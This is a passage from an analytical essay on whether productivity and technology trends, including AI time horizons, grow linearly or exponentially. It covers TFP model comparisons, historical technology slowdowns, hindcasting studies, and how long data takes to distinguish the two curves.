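and the exponential model has the same form, with the logarithm of A in place of A and a growth rate g(t) in place of b(t). A procedure called a Kalman filter estimates the current trend from past data alone, by splitting each year's surprise into noise and a change of trend. On a scale where American TFP was 1 in 1890, the estimated yearly gain is about 0.02 until the 1930s, reaches 0.07 by 1950 and then stays near that value. The estimated growth rate is less stable. It rises to around 2% in the middle of the century and drifts downwards from the 1970s.

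Each model then produces a ten-year forecast for every year, as a spread of probabilities and not a single number. A model earns a high score when it gave a high probability to what later happened. Jones and colleagues add up the logarithms of the scores, take the difference D between the two models, and convert it into a posterior probability for the additive one:

π · e^(D/4) / (π · e^(D/4) + 1 − π)

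Here π is the prior probability, set at just 0.1. The formula uses D/4 where ordinary Bayesian updating would use D, because the ordinary rule produces wild swings when neither model is exactly true and the noise is not quite normal. The posterior probability hovers around 0.1 until about the 1970s, then climbs and, apart from a short dip in the 2000s, stays close to 1. In a simpler comparison of single-number forecasts, the additive model's mean squared error is less than half that of the exponential model.

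Solow could not have seen this in his data, which ran from 1909 to 1949. If the test includes only those years, the posterior probabilities hardly differ from the priors, because the acceleration of the 1930s looks a lot like the upward bend of an exponential. Jones and colleagues call his choice reasonable given the evidence he had.

A posterior probability close to 1 is probably too high, though. Ten-year forecasts made in successive years share nine of their ten years, so the sum of scores counts much of the same evidence up to ten times, and dividing by four only partly corrects for this. A D of 24 raises the probability of the additive model from 10% to 98%. Dividing D by ten instead, as a crude allowance for the overlap, raises it from 10% to 55%. Philippon's 2023 version allowed for the overlap and still gave a probability of one, but it treated the estimated trends as known exactly,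 which makes any forecast look more precise than it is.

The comparison also covers only two models. Jones and colleagues say they can reject the strong curvature of an exponential but cannot rule out some models with weaker curvature. Sub-exponential paths somewhat faster than a straight line, with k between 1 and 2, are still possible.

Jones and colleagues made more modest claims as 2026 went on. In the February version of their paper, they report strong evidence for additive growth "across countries and time periods". In the July version, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, they claim strong evidence only for the United States, where they now call growth "conditionally additive". For other countries, they say only that the figures are "consistent with the additive model but not with the exponential one". "Conditionally" means that next year's expected gain, given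 what is known today, does not grow in proportion to the level of productivity, but the trend itself can still jump.

The February version also concludes that φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole. That would require roughly constant research effort, which Bloom and colleagues' figures contradict. Jones and colleagues accept that the additive model does not explain why research productivity is falling.

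### Do professional forecasters expect a straight line?

Professional forecasters have a reason to use whatever model works, while academic economists may like the exponential because it is convenient. Jones and colleagues looked at two sets of forecasts for output per hour. One is from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asked for ten-year forecasts from 1992 to 2022. The other is from the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president and has published projections almost every year since 1983. They converted both sets into forecasts of TFP and tested whether the exponential or the linear model explained them better.

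For the survey, the additive model had a probability close to 1. The result was nearly the same for the Council's forecasts until a run of optimistic ones between 2017 and 2021. More surprisingly, where the survey and the additive model differed, the model was usually more accurate, especially between 2010 and 2020.

This is weaker evidence about the shape of growth than it looks. Forecasters in the survey give one number, the average growth rate over the next ten years. At 1% a year, compound growth adds 10.5% in a decade and a straight line adds 10%, so their answers can't show which curve they had in mind. The test can show that forecasters lowered their growth rates as actual growth fell, but someone who believed in exponential growth and kept revising the rate downwards would leave the same record. Philippon replies that an exponential that needs constant downward revision is only approximating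 a straight line. That is a fair criticism of the exponential model, but it doesn't show that the forecasters had given it up.

### How much of the advantage is noise?

American productivity growth has become much steadier. According to Philippon, the standard deviation of the yearly growth rate fell from 4.9% before the Second World War to 1.5% after it. An exponential model whose noise is a constant percentage can't reproduce this fall. Philippon counts it as a success for the additive model, in which the noise stays the same in absolute terms and so becomes a smaller percentage of productivity as productivity rises. The standard deviation of the yearly gains hardly changed, at 0.13 before the war and 0.11 since.

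But growth can become steadier without becoming linear. One critic of the 2022 version repeated the comparison on American data since 1954 and found the data about 50 times as probable under the additive model as under the exponential one. When the critic let the noise shrink over time in both models, the ratio fell to about 1.6. That would move a reader from even odds to 61% confidence in the additive model, which is weak support from half a century of data.

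The disagreement is largely about how far ahead the forecasts look. The critic scored one-year forecasts, and over a single year a line and an exponential almost coincide. Philippon's 2023 test was also inconclusive at one year, but not at the longer horizons. Jones and colleagues later allowed the volatility to change three times in each model, and on ten-year forecasts the additive model still ended close to 1. The treatment of noise therefore explains most of the additive model's advantage at short range, but apparently not its advantage at long range.

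### Catching up, and the trouble with a residual

Most of the 23 countries add less support for linear growth than one might expect. A country behind the technological frontier grows quickly while it can copy from richer ones and slows as it runs out of things to copy, whether the frontier advances linearly or exponentially. Philippon's most striking example is Taiwan, where TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, almost in a straight line, but it is also one of the least informative because Taiwan was catching up. He suggests that such countries are limited by how fast they can put ideas to use, not by the flow of new ones. That may well be true, but it means their growth is poor evidence of how fast new ideas arrive.

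The February version of Jones and colleagues' paper has unresolved problems here too. The data for China don't clearly favor either model, because productivity there stagnated until about 1980 and then grew rapidly. In the text, Ireland is the one country where the additive model does worse, but in the accompanying table of errors that country is Greece, where the additive model's errors are 59% larger. So it was sensible to narrow the claim to the United States.

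Tyler Cowen, an economist who discussed the 2022 version on the blog Marginal Revolution, had two other worries. One is that TFP may be a "meaning-poor residual" that depends on an arbitrary line between innovation and investment. If companies increasingly get new technology by buying new equipment, some of the progress is counted in K instead of A, and TFP growth looks slower. One of the two American datasets in Philippon's own paper supports him. In a version of it that also adjusts for workers' education, TFP slows in later years even compared with a straight line, so the straightness depends partly on what economists leave in the residual.

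Cowen also worries that gross domestic product (GDP), which isn't inferred as a residual, looked exponential in rich countries until recently. Lange and colleagues tested this for GDP per head in 18 of these countries. They let the yearly gain grow at a rate r, so that r = 0 is a straight line. With data from 1960 to 2013, r = 0 fitted best in 11 countries. When they stopped in 2007, before the financial crisis, it fitted best in only four. The result depends so heavily on one recession that it is weak evidence for linear growth.

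For the United States up to 2007, the best-fitting r was 0.74% by two of the three criteria and 1.1% by the other. With exponential growth, the gain in GDP per head would grow as fast as GDP per head itself, at about 2% a year. If TFP grew in a straight line, the gain would grow by about 0.7% a year over the same period, including the effect of the extra capital that higher TFP makes worthwhile (taking α as one third and hours per person as constant). The estimate of r is too rough to put much weight on how close the match is, but the comparison shows how Cowen and Philippon could both be right, since GDP can curve upwards even when TFP grows in a straight line.

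### Four centuries and three breaks

Nobody, including Philippon, thinks a single line fits the long run. He estimates productivity at the technological frontier using British GDP per head for the period before modern statistics and American TFP from 1930. He finds no growth before about 1650 and three periods of linear growth since then. The last column of the table is calculated from his figures.

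| Period | Yearly gain (level in 1930 = 100) | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.94% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2019 | 4.2 | 4.4% | 0.9% |

Within each period the growth rate falls, as it must when growth is linear, and at each break it jumps. Philippon links the breaks to general-purpose technologies, which are inventions used across the whole economy. The 1930 break came when factories and households widely adopted electricity and the combustion engine, decades after their invention. The 1650 break is harder to explain because it came well before the steam engine. His early data don't include hours worked, so part of that rise may come from people working more.

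The ninefold jump in 1930 is exaggerated because the series also switches from Britain to the United States that year. In the American data alone, the estimates by Jones and colleagues rise from 0.02 to 0.07, or about 3.5-fold. That is still a large break. A statistical search of the American data from 1890 to 2019 dates it to 1933 and finds no other breaks.

Adding breaks to a model makes it more flexible, so it fits the data better whether or not it is true. A line with three breaks has 11 adjustable numbers (three dates, four slopes and four levels of noise), while a plain exponential has two. One critic simulated 133 years of exponential growth and found that a line with a single break consistently fitted the simulated data better than the exponential that had produced it. When the exponential was given the same breaks as the line, it fitted the British series better than the line did,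 by a factor of more than 3,000, although the critic warned that the fitting program might not have found the best version of either model.

Jones and colleagues have answered this objection for the American data. They compared the models with two breaks each, then with two breaks in the exponential model and only one in the additive model. The additive model performed better both times. They did not run these tests on the British series, so the evidence for linear growth between 1650 and 1930 is much weaker than the evidence for the years since.

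*Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a Roots of Progress essay on the 2022 version, finds the twentieth-century evidence compelling but asks what governs the breaks. Growth has been faster than exponential over the very long run, so the breaks would have to become larger or more frequent. A small constant chance of a break each year does not explain why they would. The essay also asks why computers have not caused a break and whether the next one is late.

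Philippon's 2023 version contains a partial answer. In any year there is a probability p that a new general-purpose technology arrives and resets the yearly gain:

new b = ξ · A

where A is the level of productivity at that moment and ξ (xi) is the growth rate with which the new period begins. With p = 0 growth stays on one line for ever, and with p = 1 it is exponential. Three breaks since 1650 suggest a p of about 0.8% a year. Because the new gain is proportional to the level, later breaks bring larger gains without any further assumption. But ξ itself also rose, from 0.35% to 4.4%, and the model has no explanation for that.

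This answer is a large concession, because ideas now add up within a period but multiply from one period to the next. It also weakens one of Philippon's more intuitive arguments, a thought experiment in which the American break of 1930 comes twenty years earlier. Under exponential growth, TFP today would be 58% higher and output per hour twice as high, which he finds wildly implausible. Under linear growth, TFP would be only 10% higher. With occasional breaks, the gain from an early start is more than 10%, because the next break starts from a higher level.

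### What survives

A constant percentage growth rate describes American TFP since the Second World War poorly. Forecasts based on it were too high for decades, and allowing for changing volatility or extra breaks does not fix the problem. A straight line does better, and a gently rising curve might do equally well. The choice matters for long forecasts. With population held constant, Philippon's exponential model predicts that American GDP in 2060 will be twice its 2020 level, with a range from 1.6 to 2.6 times. His additive model predicts 1.59 times, with a range from 1.42 to 1.76.

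Every break he finds at the frontier was upward. In the four centuries he studies, the leading economy never grew exponentially for a long time and then settled into linear growth. Instead, gains stayed roughly steady for generations and then jumped to a higher level. If such jumps arrive at random with a probability of 0.8% a year, the chance of at least one in the next twenty years is about 15%, though an estimate based on three events is hardly more than a guess.

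Productivity has fallen below a straight-line trend in some countries behind the frontier. As a fraction of the American level in 1947, the yearly gain in the euro area fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012. Denmark's stayed at 0.026 and America's rose slightly. The euro area and Japan have therefore slowed even relative to linear growth, and by more than Philippon would expect from the end of catching up.

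Total productivity can also grow linearly while individual technologies improve exponentially. During the four decades of Moore's law up to 2014, American TFP rose by roughly the same amount each year as it had since 1950. This might complicate forecasts of AI's economic effects, because it shows that one technology can improve exponentially for forty years without making the whole economy's productivity do the same.

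## How did other fast-improving technologies slow down?

Several of the technologies behind American productivity growth improved exponentially for decades, though productivity itself may have risen linearly. Some of those technologies have since slowed down, and forecasters use them as precedents for AI. They choose a group of comparable cases, called a reference class, record how each trend ended, and ask which of the causes could apply again. The forecast depends heavily on which cases they choose, because people remember trends that lasted unusually long or stopped abruptly more readily than ordinary ones.

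### Five trends and what became of them

The table covers five measures often cited as precedents. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the early rates for disks and solar modules. The doubling times are calculated from the growth in each period.

| Measure | Fast phase | Doubling time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official airspeed record | 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939 | 8 years | 17 years per doubling until 1976 (3,530 km/h), then no new record |
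| Processor clock speed | 0.74 MHz in 1971 to 3.8 GHz in 2004 | 2.7 years | About 6 GHz in 2024, less than one doubling in 20 years |
| Disk storage per dollar | A 20-year series | 14 months | Nearly 5 years per doubling, 2009–2022 |
| World cereal yield | 1.4 tonnes per hectare in 1961 to 2.8 around 1990 | 29 years | About 4.1 tonnes in 2020, so the next doubling will take about twice as long |
| Solar modules, watts per dollar | 1980 to 2013 | 7 years | Faster improvement |

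The **airspeed** record stopped rising in 1976 because nobody was willing to pay for the next generation of engine. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the record's growth to three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better type replaced it. The SR-71, an American spy plane whose engines worked partly as ramjets at top speed, set the last record. Faster flight was possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft, had flown at about 7,270 km/h in 1967. Airlines tried Concorde from 1976 to 2003, then went back to the speeds of the late 1950s. Before it stopped, the record's growth was slower than exponential but faster than linear. It rose by about 22 km/h a year up to 1939 and 75 km/h a year from then until 1976.

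**Clock speed**, the number of steps a processor takes per second, leveled off because of heat. Faster switching produces more heat, and until the early 2000s engineers compensated by lowering the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors. This stopped working at around one volt, because transistors that small leak too much current. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years for at least another decade. Chipmakers used the extra transistors for several processors side by side, and for graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once and later became the main hardware for AI. Programs that can't split up their work gained much less.

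**Disk storage** comes closest to a shift from exponential to linear progress. Its cost fell by 44% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, but then fell more slowly, from about 10 cents per gigabyte in 2009 to about 1.5 cents in 2022. A dollar therefore bought 67 gigabytes in 2022 instead of 10, but at the old exponential rate it would have bought nearly 19,000. If progress had continued linearly from 2009 at the speed implied by the old rate, a dollar would have bought 85 gigabytes, so progress over the whole period was slightly slower than linear. These two endpoints don't show how steady it was in between. Progress slowed partly because the magnetic grains that store the data had become so small that ordinary warmth could flip them. In the early 2000s, engineers were already working on drives that use a more stable material and heat it with a laser during writing, but manufacturers did not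 ship them in volume until about 2024. By then flash memory had replaced disks in most laptops, which left a smaller market to fund the research.

**Cereal yields** had no exponential phase. The world average has risen by slightly under 0.05 tonnes per hectare a year since 1961, so its annual growth rate has fallen from over 3% to about 1%. American corn yields barely changed between the 1860s and the 1930s, when hybrid seed, and later cheap fertiliser, began to raise them. This upward break resembles those Philippon finds in productivity. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping corn yields growing linearly has taken increasing research effort.

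**Solar power** has not slowed down as a product, even though official forecasters expected year after year that its growth would level off.

### What happens when the next S-curve is late

A long exponential can consist of many S-curves, one for each generation of a technology. Suppose each generation improves performance tenfold over ten years and then stops improving, just as the next one starts. Performance then grows by an average of about 26% a year, and over many decades the curve looks almost like a smooth exponential. If one generation arrives five years late, progress stops for five years and then resumes at the old rate, but performance remains permanently at about a third of the level the old trend would have reached.

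Delays would make such a chain linear only if the waits lengthened in proportion to the level, from ten years to a hundred and then to a thousand. If the waits only doubled each time, the path would have long flat stretches but would still end up well above a straight line. A chain also becomes linear, without any delays, if each generation adds a fixed amount instead of multiplying what came before. Cereals may be an example, since a new variety or a better fertiliser regime adds some number of tonnes per hectare, and there is no obvious reason why the next should add more.

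*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which also fits S-curves to AI data, proves that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points starts out exponential, keeps growing until the last inflection point, and then levels off unless a new breakthrough adds another curve. In that model, all the curves are rising from the start. If they are equally steep, each one stops contributing to growth once it passes its inflection point, so the percentage growth rate steps down well before the end, which would warn a forecaster. The tenfold example gives no such warning, because each generation contributes nothing until its turn comes, and the last decade of growth looks just like the first.

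The frontiers of real technologies move in steps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components to track the best products on the market each year on 29 measures, such as memory speed. They defined a substantial advance as a rise of at least 26% in the frontier. Of 63 episodes of such advances, 49 were over within a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average, although a high share is likely when the windows are chosen to start with a jump. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, report a similar pattern of radical resets and smaller refinements in data that include 385 AI tasks and over 2,000 data-science competitions.

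A year or two without progress is therefore weak evidence that a trend has ended. The next advance is also hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict advances in 204 measures from the frontier's history, then added twenty market indicators, such as competition between manufacturers. Adding the indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years. When the model with these indicators gave an advance a 30% to 40% chance, one happened 10% of the time.

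### The levelling-off that did not come

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year, and edition after edition had the world's yearly additions of solar power levelling off. This amounted to forecasting a shift from exponential to linear growth in the installed total, and postponing it annually. Astral Codex Ten discusses a chart by A. E. Hoekstra in which the actual additions keep climbing past one flat forecast after another. (The agency calls its paths scenarios under stated policies, not predictions, but plenty of readers took them as predictions.)

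Costs also fell faster than expected. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. If the cost had kept falling by 10% a year, it would have reached about 27 cents in 2024, but Chinese factories were selling modules for around 10 cents a watt that year. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many published projections are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries.

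Fitting an S-curve would not have been reliable either. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated technologies with known ceilings and applied the standard fitting methods to the early part of each curve. The estimated ceiling tended to be too low, and the bias could persist even when 30% of the curve was visible. Someone who fits an S-curve early is therefore likely to predict a slowdown too soon, whatever they believe about the technology.

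Exponential extrapolations have also failed, though these failures get much less attention. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond noted that under a simple extrapolation, solar energy would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar power reached about 7% of electricity in 2024, and most energy use is not electric, so the extrapolation will miss by a wide margin. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

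Within individual countries, the growth of solar and wind power has already become roughly linear. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth usually stops accelerating when the technology supplies only about 3% of a country's electricity. It then continues at around 0.7 percentage points a year, with faster and slower spells. For solar, the middle half of countries grow by between 0.3 and 1.9 points a year. The causes lie mostly outside the technology itself. *Policy-driven growth of technologies to accelerate climate action* (Jewell and Cherp) describes steady growth as a phase in which governments have to manage barriers, and observes that support policies don't necessarily shrink as a technology matures.

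Even if a technology grows linearly in each country, its world total can accelerate as long as new countries keep adopting it. World growth would become linear once most countries had done so. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) does not forecast such a shift soon for solar power. Its median forecast is that solar will supply 85 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, nearly three times the electricity the world generates today from all sources, with a 90% range from 18 to 290. If the world instead followed the typical national pace from 2024 on, solar would reach 25% of electricity by 2050, or 56% at the 75th percentile of national paces. If total generation doubles to about 60 petawatt-hours, those shares would be 15 and 34 petawatt-hours.

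Both groups tested their methods on past data, so neither forecast is careless. The high forecast draws on long-run data for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Wagenvoort included only technologies with a complete S-curve, so those that stalled halfway are likely to be missing. This is some reason to lean towards the lower end of the range.

### How constant rates did across many technologies

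Researchers use hindcasting to estimate how often a forecaster would have done well by assuming a constant percentage rate, which famous cases can't show. They forecast using only the data available in some past year, then compare the forecast with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six rules for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the paper drops it from the comparison.

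The two laws tied because production was growing exponentially too. If cost falls at a rate m and cumulative production grows at a rate g, then

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−m/g)

and the data can't tell whether time or production is doing the work. The difference would matter a great deal in a slowdown. Take a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year while cumulative production grows by 30%, so that m/g is about one third. If factories then hold their yearly output constant, cumulative production grows linearly, and what a dollar buys eventually grows with the cube root of time, which is slower than a straight line. Under Moore's law nothing would change. Nagy and colleagues had few cases that could settle the matter, since production rarely fell much in their database and nearly always grew roughly exponentially.

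Knowing how much an industry produces has not helped much in predicting unexpected changes either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Farmer and Lafond treated progress as a random walk, in which the logarithm of cost falls by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, and shocks accumulate. They started from 66 technologies, kept the 53 that had clearly improved, and made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Each forecast used only the last five yearly changes. For this model, the expected squared error, measured in units of a technology's usual yearly volatility, is

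(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is now the number of yearly changes used and τ (tau) the number of years ahead. The τ comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m from having misjudged the trend, which is why it takes over at long range. With m = 5, the typical error is about 4.5 times the yearly volatility at five years and 14 times at twenty. Real squared errors were about twice as large, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years bad ones. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly all horizons.

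For solar modules, the method used 33 yearly price changes and gave a median forecast of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, in 2013 dollars. One standard deviation was a factor of nearly three in either direction, and the forecast gave a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. A constant rate of improvement can therefore be a good central forecast even when a severe slowdown is possible.

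Their forecasts improved as they used more years of history, up to the sixteen they tried in the main test, as expected if rates of improvement were fairly stable. When they forecast more than eleven years ahead, actual progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few technologies had series long enough for this test. The data did contain trend breaks, but they were not frequent or large enough to ruin the forecasts.

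This is good evidence against expecting any given exponential to break soon, but weaker evidence against a gradual slide towards linear growth, which nobody tested as an alternative. A forecaster who re-estimates the rate every year from the last five changes will follow a slowing trend without noticing that it isn't exponential. The choice of technologies also favours constant rates. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 series, including nuclear electricity, because they showed no significant improvement over the full period. A forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude them. Of the remaining 53 series, 39 are chemicals and metals, many with data from a book published in 1972, which can't include anything that happened to those trends after the 1973 oil crisis.

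Wagenvoort examined the early growth of technologies more directly, using 131 data series on the adoption or production of a technology. He looked at the first 10% of each series' rise to its ceiling. In 89% of the series, the growth rate showed no significant trend. Growth slowed in 14 of the 15 exceptions, mostly at the very start. Some series had only five or six observations, so the test could easily miss a modest slowdown.

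The S-curve that fits his 120 mature technologies best has the growth rate

k × (1 − (Y/L)^(2/3))

where Y is the current level, L the ceiling and k the initial rate. By 10% of the ceiling the rate has already fallen by about a fifth, and by 35% it has halved. Between roughly 31% and 63% of the ceiling, the yearly gain stays within 10% of its peak. A technology that starts out growing at 30% a year takes about six years to cross that nearly straight stretch.

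### Which precedents fit AI

The evidence so far mixes performance (airspeed), cost (disks) and deployment (national solar power), which need not slow down together. Solar modules, for example, kept getting cheaper while national deployment became linear. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) explains that even measures of deployment, such as total stocks, yearly additions and market shares, are not interchangeable. A market share has to level off below 100%, but the stock behind it can keep growing with the market. Tankwa also warns against treating S-curves as laws or causes, since they only summarise what happened. The share of companies that use AI will follow some such curve whether or not the models keep improving, so a flattening in that share would not show that AI had stopped improving. Time horizons measure performance, so airspeed and clock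 speed are closer precedents for them than solar power is.

These examples suggest different outcomes for AI, though. Clock speed is a property of one component, and when it stalled, engineers found other ways to get more computing done. Farmer and Lafond even cite studies in which computing over long periods improved faster than exponentially. AI developers have already made at least one similar switch, from pretraining to later stages of training as their source of gains. Demand for AI is also still growing, whereas demand for faster aircraft gave out. But even when a technology serves a general purpose, a new way to improve it may not arrive. People need to travel at least as much as they need to compute, yet airliners have flown at about the same speed for more than sixty years.

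## How soon can data tell a straight line from an exponential?

The precedents conflict, so forecasters will have to rely on measurements of AI itself to tell whether its progress has turned linear. The shift becomes visible only when the gap between the straight line and the exponential exceeds the ordinary scatter in the data. A short, rough calculation suggests that this takes at least ten years for American productivity and one or two years for AI.

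### The calculation for productivity

Jones and colleagues work through a simple case before they turn to their formal test. Productivity starts at 1 and initially grows at a known rate g. After t years the exponential has reached e^(gt), while the straight line has reached 1 + gt. With x standing for gt, the gap between them is e^x − 1 − x. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of σ (sigma), and the forecaster wants the paths to be n standard deviations apart, the condition is

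e^x − 1 − x ≥ nσ

For small x the left side is close to x²/2, which gives a waiting time of

t ≈ √(2nσ)/g

With growth of 2% a year, noise of 1% and a required gap of two standard deviations, the square root is 0.2 and the wait is ten years. If the noise is a percentage of the level, it grows with the level, and Jones and colleagues put the wait at about 12 years (solving the condition without rounding gives a little under 11). Halving the growth rate doubles the wait, but the noise has to quadruple to double it.

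Ten years is a best case, because the forecaster in this example knows the initial growth rate, the size of the noise and the date from which the paths diverge. The example also assumes that each year's error disappears before the next measurement, which is its least realistic assumption. A recession or a war can lower productivity permanently, and in the formal models of Jones and colleagues such shocks accumulate, so the scatter grows with the square root of time. With shocks of 1.5% a year, about the volatility of American productivity growth since the Second World War, the gap between the paths takes about 36 years to reach two standard deviations, instead of ten. That fits their test, in which the American data were not enough to tell the two paths apart until about the 1970s, four decades after productivity growth picked up.

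### The same calculation for AI

AI moves so much faster that the wait shrinks from decades to months. The errors in time horizons are roughly proportional to the horizon, so it makes sense to compare logarithms. The exponential's logarithm is x and the line's is ln(1 + x). Suppose the noise in the logarithm is 0.5, meaning that a typical reading is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.65. Two standard deviations then equal 1, and the condition becomes

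x − ln(1 + x) = 1

The solution is x ≈ 2.15, or 3.1 of the old doubling times. That is 1.8 years if horizons had been doubling every seven months, or 0.9 years with the 3.6-month doubling time in the latest update from Kinniment and colleagues. By then the exponential would have grown 8.6-fold and the line 3.1-fold.

These figures are illustrative and depend on the noise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to noise of about 0.64. The table shows how the wait changes with the noise.

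| Noise in the logarithm | Typical error | Wait at a 7-month doubling time | Wait at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3-fold | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 0.5 | 1.65-fold | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.64 | 1.9-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |

The scatter around the trend is probably smaller than the interval for a single model suggests, because all models attempt largely the same tasks and so share many errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. A systematic error as large as the differences between testers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor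 does not change the growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger testers, a bias that remains untested.

The calculation also assumes that the forecaster has a single reading, knows the old growth rate exactly and knows when the shift began. It further assumes that linear growth continues at the speed the exponential had reached at that moment. More readings would shorten the wait. Averaging four independent readings taken close together would halve the noise, equivalent to moving from the second row of the table to the first. Uncertainty about the old trend or the date of the shift would lengthen the wait.

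Even under these assumptions, the forecaster has only an even chance of detecting the shift when the gap reaches two standard deviations. If progress has turned linear, half of all readings at that point will lie above the line, and so less than two standard deviations below the old exponential. To detect the shift about 84% of the time with the same threshold, the forecaster needs a gap of three standard deviations. With noise of 0.5, the gap takes 2.4 years to grow that large at the slower pace and 1.2 years at the faster one.

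The test also needs tasks long enough to tell the two paths apart. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, even the straight line would reach almost 38 hours by the time the two paths were far enough apart to distinguish. Cotra notes that the set contained only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A forecaster could easily mistake the limits of such a test for a slowdown in AI.

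### Slower is easier to see than linear

So far the only candidates have been the old exponential and a straight line, but a forecaster who has ruled out the old exponential still has to consider a slower exponential.

In the earlier case with a seven-month doubling time, the level after 1.8 years on the straight line is 3.1 times what it was at the shift. An exponential that doubles every 13 months passes through the same start and end points, and between them the line is always less than 20% above it. With readings that are typically off by a factor of 1.65, nobody could tell which of the two had produced the data.

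The paths separate again later because the slower exponential keeps accelerating when measured in hours, while the line does not. A forecaster who fixes the slower exponential's doubling time at 13 months will see a new gap of two standard deviations about 4.5 years after the shift, or 2.3 years if the original doubling time was 3.6 months. Someone who keeps re-estimating the slower rate will need longer. So a forecaster can detect a slowdown fairly soon, but needs more than twice as long to establish that it is linear.

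A ceiling is harder to find than either. The usual S-curve has the formula

level = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and m the date of the inflection point. Long before that date the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the level is close to K · e^(−rm) · e^(rt). K and m then affect the curve only through their combined value K · e^(−rm). A forecaster can double the ceiling, move the inflection point one doubling time later, and get almost exactly the same early curve.

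The S-curve also falls below its initial exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, it is 5% below the exponential, a gap too small to notice in time-horizon data. With noise of 0.5, a single reading would not be two standard deviations below the exponential until the curve had reached 63% of its ceiling, which is after the inflection point at 50%. Someone who announces an inflection point before it arrives is therefore relying mostly on the assumption that the path is an S-curve.

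### How to compare curves

Forecasters usually start by checking which curve best fits the data they already have. METR's exponential fits well, explaining 98% of the variation in the logarithm of leading models' horizons. But a series that has doubled many times can easily reach a figure that high, and a gentle bend could account for some of the remaining 2%. Judging curves by fit also favours flexible ones, as it did with the breaks in the productivity data, because they can follow the noise.

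**Penalties for extra parameters** are one remedy. A parameter is a number the forecaster may adjust to make the curve fit, such as its starting level or its growth rate. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common scoring rule, charges a fee for each:

BIC = N · ln(mean squared error) + p · ln(N)

N is the number of observations, p is the number of parameters, and the model with the lowest score is preferred. With 15 observations, adding a third parameter lowers the score only if it reduces the mean squared error by at least about a sixth. Adding two parameters, such as the date of a break and the new slope after it, requires a reduction of at least 30%.

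**Forecasts of unseen data** are a better test, since a curve that only fits the noise will forecast badly. This is the hindcasting that researchers applied to older technologies, repeated with each new observation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves this way on four measures of AI, starting from as few as four or five data points and judging the curves mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead.

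Progress had sped up on three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks). A pair of straight lines fit best overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But several other accelerating curves fit each of these measures about as well. Epoch AI checked this by dropping observations to see whether the best-fitting curve changed, and concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Only about a year of its data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change in trend.

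Only one of Epoch AI's eight candidate curves, a line with a single break at a freely chosen date, could have shown a recent slowdown. Five of the others can only bend upwards, one has a constant slope, and one allows a change only when reasoning models came in. This list is reasonable for a study of whether AI has accelerated, but a forecaster looking for linear growth would need a different one.

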